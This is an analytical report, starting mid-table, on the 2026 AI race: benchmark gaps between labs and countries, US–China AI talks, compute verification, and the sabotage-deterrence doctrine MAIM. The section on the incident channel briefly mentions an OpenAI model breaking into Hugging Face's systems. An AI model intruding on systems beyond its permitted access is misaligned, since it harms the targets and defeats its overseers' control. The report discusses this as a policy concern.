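| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | April 2026 | 8 months |

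### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which subject is measured. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In mid-October the two OpenAI models were seven and six months old.

Chinese models may do worse at hacking because of how their developers train them. The Decoder notes that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit American accusations that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, so it helps little with the many hacking requests that American models refuse. This explanation is a guess, and CAISI's estimate for Kimi K3 is also shaky because it rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. CAISI called the comparison preliminary.

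The measured gap between developers also depends on whether they can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8–10 months behind on the eight with private questions, but only 4–6 months behind on the nine with public ones. Public questions get into training data, sometimes by accident, and this seems to raise the followers' scores more than the leaders'. The private tests may also cover skills that open models happen to lack.

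CAISI's eight-month estimate is already dated, because DeepSeek V4 Pro came before both of Moonshot's recent models. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, it beat Fable 5 in a test of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American leaders had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. Kimi K3 was still three months behind on Raschka's index, so the headline was exaggerated. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, more accurately called Kimi K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since R1.

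The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also has a stake in the answer. When CAISI published a test of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement from NIST, which houses CAISI, that "American AI dominates". The British institute put DeepSeek V4 Pro only four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, where Chinese models tend to do badly. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month overall gap therefore looks high, although the choice of tests, rather than bias, could explain the difference.

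Headlines understate the statistical error in comparisons of Chinese and American models. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its general index, with an error range from 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro had passed 151.6 five months earlier. If Kimi K2.6's true score were 148.4, GPT-5 would have passed it more than eight months earlier. If it were 159.3, Kimi K2.6 would have been ahead of every public model on the day it came out. These comparisons treat the American scores as exact, although they also have statistical error.

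Comparing models over several years is also hard because older tests have become too easy. According to SemiAnalysis, the tests that defined the frontier in June 2023 were simple multiple-choice questions and the like. Almost any good model now gets nearly full marks on such tests, so they would show no gap between models.

A gap of about three months on general tests and six or seven in cybersecurity is the best current estimate for open Chinese models.

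### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic leads on both of Artificial Analysis' general indexes. Its Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the better-known one, the Intelligence Index (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). It averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Moonshot briefly overtook OpenAI and Google on the same index with Kimi K3.1 Pro. When the model launched, Willison reported that it scored 55, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53.

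GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first on Epoch AI's general index in October with 169 points each, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap equals about two and a half months of progress. But Epoch AI recalculates the scores as results come in, and a revision can be as large as the gap. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had 166 points at launch, three fewer than in October.

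The order changes by field. Lee found that Astra had set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. SemiAnalysis tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law and AI research. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first despite doing badly at software engineering. They called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon a big improvement but still overrated.

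Task length is no longer a good way to compare the companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR to estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% chance of completing tasks about 12 hours long. That matches Huxiu's figure for Astra, which came out seven months later and scores far higher on Epoch AI's index. METR probably has too few tasks that long to tell the models apart, so a real tie is unlikely.

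Mozilla also estimated from task length that open models were 4.4 months behind. The length of the tasks closed models can finish doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla put the doubling time for open models at only 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued. But the estimate depends on very little Chinese data. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that METR had last tested a Chinese model in November 2025, when Kimi K2 managed tasks of 58 minutes. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already more than eight months old.

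The computer game Slay the Spire gives a clearer result for long strings of decisions. A player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower, and an early mistake can lose the game an hour later. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra wins 98% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and Astra 17%, while models from other companies win almost none. The best human players win about 85%.

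### Research mathematics

OpenAI has published by far the most new mathematics. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems computers can't solve even approximately. The model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and made publishable progress on roughly one in 11.

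Anthropic has fewer known results. A research system using one of its unreleased models proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by the third day of work, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used its newest AI to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check, in 30 hours. Mathematicians had known the theorem was true since the 1990s, so the achievement was writing out every step. Google DeepMind has built an "AI co-mathematician" but hadn't released it when Epoch AI listed it in May.

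On published results, OpenAI is ahead in mathematics. But the number of theorems a company proves depends partly on how many problems it tries and how much compute it uses, and Anthropic may have used its compute for something else.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI wanted to know whether models could do its employees' jobs, so it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. These included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating data centers and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Graders checked the results against the standard they would apply to a colleague's work.

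Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the work over to the models. They may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so 65% doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to that point. Every task would have needed revision if a person had handed it in.

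Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup first. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, made a chart too cluttered to read.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the November round used newer models and that, again, none of the six met the standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while OpenAI's did not change. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models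 tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts.

The trial involved only one small organization and 11 tasks. But it tested almost exactly what the plain definition of general AI requires, which is work that a skilled person's employer would accept.

Anthropic also led in two larger tests, with models that are now about six months old. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animation and web apps, and human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The other test simulates office projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of messages and files. Fable 5 came first but met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according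 to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

### Japan and Russia

Independent rankings have little information on Japanese and Russian models. The leading models on Raschka's index are all Chinese or American. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model on the index, so any open-weight model from a Japanese or Russian company should be more than three months behind the frontier, and probably much more. Noetra has no model to test yet.

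Sber ran its own comparison of GigaChat with DeepSeek's models, so it could choose the questions, the settings and which DeepSeek versions to test. Questions in Russian would also favor a model built for Russian speakers. The comparison may be honest, but it doesn't establish how far GigaChat is from the frontier, and DeepSeek is no longer the best Chinese developer on these indexes.

### What outsiders cannot see

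All these gaps are between models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, he measures the gap for Amazon's Ergo from the release of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, in April, and counting from then would add about two months. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true gap between the countries could be longer or shorter than the public one.

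It is even harder to see how much AI speeds up research inside a laboratory. According to Latent Space, when OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the model as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Linford reports that evaluators think Anthropic's pace has doubled. Neither statement shows how much of the gain comes from AI, because a laboratory that gets more chips or hires more people will also speed up. The most useful evidence would be an experiment in which a laboratory gave some teams its best model and others an old one, then compared their results, but no company has an obvious reason to publish that.

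### Whether a lead of months could grow

Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and AI then doubles the speed of the leader's research for a year while the follower continues at the old speed. The leader makes 24 months' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 12, so the lead grows from three months to 15 at that pace. A lead is usually measured by how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. That measure gives only 7.5 months, because the leader passed that level 4.5 months into the year. It therefore understates a lead when the leader is accelerating.

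The follower will probably get similar tools, though. If its research also doubles in speed once it reaches the level at which the leader's did, it stays three months behind. Three months of research then produces twice as much progress, which could matter a great deal in a military contest.

The gap can grow only if the leader has something the follower can't copy in time. The leader could keep its best research model private, use its much larger stock of chips to test more ideas than the follower can, or both. Both American leaders have these advantages over Chinese developers, but not over each other.

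Public models don't show the gap growing so far. Moonshot's two latest releases were 95 and 64 days behind, and the British institute's estimate of the gap in cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's trial also gives a reason to expect a modest effect for now, because the models were among their worst at choosing informative experiments and interpreting them correctly, which make up much of AI research. Still, a laboratory could be pulling away with unreleased models, and outsiders wouldn't find out until later.

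### Whether the leaders are close to general AI

The argument that developers are close to general AI rests on how many hard things their models can now do. Astra scores near the maximum on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. It also quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who calls the model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superb at some things and poor at others that seem easier. If a system can prove theorems that defeated specialists for decades, the next few versions will probably be able to make clearer charts.

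In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A developer can train a model on mathematics by having it try a problem thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that a computer verifies. This doesn't work for research plans, because no computer can verify that a plan is good. Progress in mathematics might therefore be weak evidence of progress in other intellectual work.

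Epoch AI's results fit their view quite well. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment, and the company that leads in mathematics was well behind on office work. But models are also improving at open-ended work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, partly because the testers gave the newer models better supporting software. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The gap between mathematics and open-ended work could still be growing if mathematics is improving faster.

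No public model is general AI yet under the plain definition. The leading models can do a great deal of skilled work, but too much of it still needs a skilled person to find the mistakes.

### Forecasts

OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, as a step toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki says it met the first goal on time, but this is OpenAI's own assessment. The company benefits when investors believe its targets, though meeting the first makes the second a little more credible.

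Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job in February 2026. The AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade. His forecast covers one person's work, so it is easier to check than most forecasts of general AI.

On the Remote Labor Index, the odds that the best AI would complete a project rose about sevenfold between October 2025 and July 2026, from one success for every 39 failures to nearly one for every five. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would complete half the projects by about March 2027 and 90% around the start of 2028. Two data points are a weak basis for this projection, and AI could still fail at the hardest projects for years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan would add that people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, will determine how soon any of it affects the world.

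General AI before 2030 is therefore a reasonable possibility, but nobody can reliably predict the year. The date is uncertain by a year or more, while only a few months separate the leading companies, so today's leader could easily lose its place before anyone develops general AI.

### A ranking for each measure

Anthropic leads on the tests that most resemble paid work, which count most under the plain definition of general AI. OpenAI leads in mathematics and on SemiAnalysis' set of specialized tasks. Google DeepMind is close to both but doesn't come first on any of these measures.

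| Measure | First | Behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' general indexes, November–December | Anthropic | Moonshot, about three months behind on Raschka's measure |
| Epoch AI's general index, October | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied | Google DeepMind, by three points |
| Cybersecurity, October | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied | Z.ai, by six to seven months |
| Software engineering, September | Anthropic | OpenAI |
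| Mathematics benchmarks and published results | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| SemiAnalysis' specialized tasks, November | OpenAI | No clear order |
| Slay the Spire, hardest level, October | OpenAI | All others, with almost no wins |
| Length of task | No clear leader | No clear order |
| Epoch AI's own work, November | Anthropic | OpenAI, by 17 points |
| Freelance projects, July | Anthropic | OpenAI |

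## Attempts by governments to slow or manage the race

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. They agreed to keep talking, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither accepted a limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. China seemed to want the talks partly to steady the wider relationship, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use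 nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan reports that they also discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing. Expectations for the next round were low. The consultant Paul Triolo thought officials might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

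The September summit in Washington produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, in the words of a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so the talks aren't only about systems far beyond human ability. China's government confirmed the channel in a one-page statement with few details, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*.

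### What the incident channel is for

The channel is supposed to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. Chinese investigators would have found an intruder using American computers and could easily have blamed American intelligence. With a working channel, American officials could have told Beijing which model was responsible, which accounts it had used and whether OpenAI had shut it down. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that cyber incidents involving AI could be misread in this way.

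Beijing would still have to believe the explanation, and a government that really had launched an attack could give the same one. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

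In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda. They cite as a precedent the agreement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. A phone line helps little if the person who answers has no authority or doesn't know the caller.

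### What Trump and Xi said about curbs

On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi sounded more open to rules, saying the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). But he didn't propose a cap on training or a date for a pause, and a government could accept his principle without slowing down.

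After the summit, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead. He put the lead at a year or more, KSL reports. Public tests suggest that American models lead open Chinese models by only months, which would leave much less time for caution than Trump's figure implies.

In Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had not defined the guardrails. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

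In the clearest result from Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and under the second wording a single drone could still choose its own target.

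Three days before that meeting, the US government had tightened its rules on chips. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing over the technology and agreeing on its military use. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he had also said before the trip that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could make releases safer on both sides without requiring either country to give up its place in the race.

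### The American argument over slowing down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow their progress so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they build but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

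Both sides of this debate want to stay ahead of China. Amodei's "toughest dilemma" was that China and other adversaries might not slow down. He proposed tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, which would give American companies enough of a lead to be careful. Johnson expects any such lead to disappear once American companies stop development. Amodei and Johnson disagree partly about how long the lead would last, which researchers can measure, and partly about how dangerous the next models will be, which is much harder to know in advance.

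Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), which first appeared in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who see the two American positions as versions of one policy. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said officials want to preserve American dominance and companies talk about slowing down to hold back competitors. "No company will actually slow down," he said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

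The experts have a point about Amodei's proposal, since it asks for restrictions on China as well as restraint at home. But Ma's prediction was already wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training that summer. State media also chose which experts to quote. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

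### Japan and Russia

Japan has promoted common standards more than limits on AI development. In 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Japan also aims to be the easiest country in which to develop AI, a goal that is hard to reconcile with such limits.

Putin opposes excessive prohibitions on AI at home, and Russia has resisted international limits on weapons. In December 2024 it was one of only three countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons; Japan supported the resolution. Putin joined Trump and Xi in a declaration in Shenzhen, but he said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Bessent described the understanding on military AI as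 one between Trump and Xi only.

Neither country has a frontier model, so neither could do much to stop a pause. A pause could help either country by giving its developers time to catch up.

### Why a pause is hard to negotiate

Suppose an American company is three months ahead of a Chinese rival and stops for six months. If the rival continues at the same pace, it will be three months ahead when the American company starts again. A pause therefore helps the company that is behind more than the leader, unless both stop.

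Even a joint pause would affect the United States and China differently, which makes it hard to design one that looks fair to both. If the pause covered only training, factories would keep making chips. Nvidia far outproduces Huawei, and much of its output goes to American companies, which could come out of a long pause with a far larger stockpile. Beijing might therefore see the pause as a trap. If the pause also covered chip production, the United States would lose that advantage, and Washington would suspect a trap too.

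Each side also doubts the other's motives. Trump thinks China wants a slowdown because it is losing, while Chinese commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant in earlier unofficial talks says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust.

Governments can reach an agreement even when they distrust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union each assumed the other would cheat if it could, but they were able to limit their missiles because they could count each other's silos by satellite. In the formal models, too, some races end in mutual restraint only if each side can see that the other has stopped.

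### How inspectors could check a limit

A limit on AI would probably apply to compute, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories. Inspectors could start with a register of every advanced chip and the data center that holds it. Checking the register would be fairly easy. If a site declared 100,000 chips but had secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, inspectors who looked for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip was missing.

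A chip register couldn't rule out a large secret training run if it missed undeclared chips, such as those smuggled into China. Before 2025, an order from President Biden, which Trump revoked, required American developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. About 32,000 H100 chips could do that much work in 90 days if they ran at 40% of their rated speed. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China would be enough for some 20 such runs at once.

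Large data centers are harder to hide. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and researchers already use such images to estimate capacity. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model being trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does for customers.

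A reporting rule is the quickest measure to introduce. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify regulators about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a rule works well on companies that fear fines, but a government running a secret program would not report it.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check reports about AI training. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the data and settings it had used. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the training to check the log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for the research institute RAND, described six approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It concluded that engineers had yet to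 build or stress-test most of the technology.

| Method | What it could establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Location and rough capacity of large data centers | Researchers use it now |
| Counting declared chips | Whether registered chips are where their owner says | Feasible, but needs access to sites |
| Finding undeclared chips | Size of a hidden stockpile | Poor; estimates of smuggling vary more than fivefold |
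| Reports on training runs | What developers admit to | In law in the EU; no system between Washington and Beijing |
| Monitoring the chips' work | Whether chips are training a forbidden model | Mostly research |

Access to data centers may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. They hold trade secrets and sometimes military secrets, and Trump said in September that a leading country doesn't "open it up". A limit on computing operations would also weaken over time, as better methods let developers get more from the same amount of computing.

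### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival gain lasting dominance through AI, so each would sabotage a rival's attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try for dominance.

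A government would escalate in steps, first spying on the rival's project and then secretly damaging its training runs. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data center. The paper recommends that governments explain these steps to each other in advance and build large data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It describes AI research done by AI systems with little human help as the most dangerous development, because such research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

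One objection to the proposal is that governments may not know when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in 2025. A better training method can matter as much as a new data center, but it would not show up in satellite images. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja defended the proposal that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their case depends heavily on espionage. They argued that a rival's spies could learn a great deal because AI companies employ thousands of people and guard their secrets poorly. That is plausible for American companies today, but less so for a secret military laboratory.

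Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. Developers keep copies of their models and can spread training across several sites or move it underground. Supporters can reply that spreading and hardening data centers takes time and money, which itself slows the project. But a state that must attack again every few months risks war each time.

That risk is the most serious objection. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND were among those who doubted in 2025 that such threats would make the competition stable. Under nuclear deterrence, a government threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first, on secret evidence about what a computer program might soon be able to do. Hendrycks and his coauthors reply that the motive for sabotage exists with or without a formal doctrine, and that openly agreed steps are safer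 than improvised ones. This is a good reason to discuss the danger with Beijing, but a weaker reason to rely on threats to prevent it.

Current events don't fit the theory very well. OpenAI's public goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is close to the most dangerous development under the theory, yet China's foreign ministry responded to the slowdown debate by warning against confrontation and calling for open development. Beijing may be preparing sabotage in secret, or it may not believe OpenAI's date. It may also doubt that the first company to get there will gain lasting dominance, which would give it little reason to attack.

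Covert sabotage would also undermine the incident channel. A damaged training run can look like a software fault, and a government that caused it would have to lie when the other side called to ask about the damage.

### The effect on the pace so far

The agreements of 2026 have had no visible effect on the speed of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their own to pause, and OpenAI resumed training its most capable models a week after the Washington summit. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot all released stronger models.

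American export controls on chips have probably slowed Chinese developers. Because the United States imposed them on a rival, they required no agreement and did not slow American companies.

Rivalry with China may have kept the pace up by giving American politicians a reason to reject a moratorium. How much this mattered is unclear, because Trump objects to strong AI regulation and might have rejected a moratorium even without China. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage, has had no measurable effect either, though successful covert sabotage might never become public.

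Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A list of incidents each government must report would make the channel more useful, but it would not require companies to slow their training.
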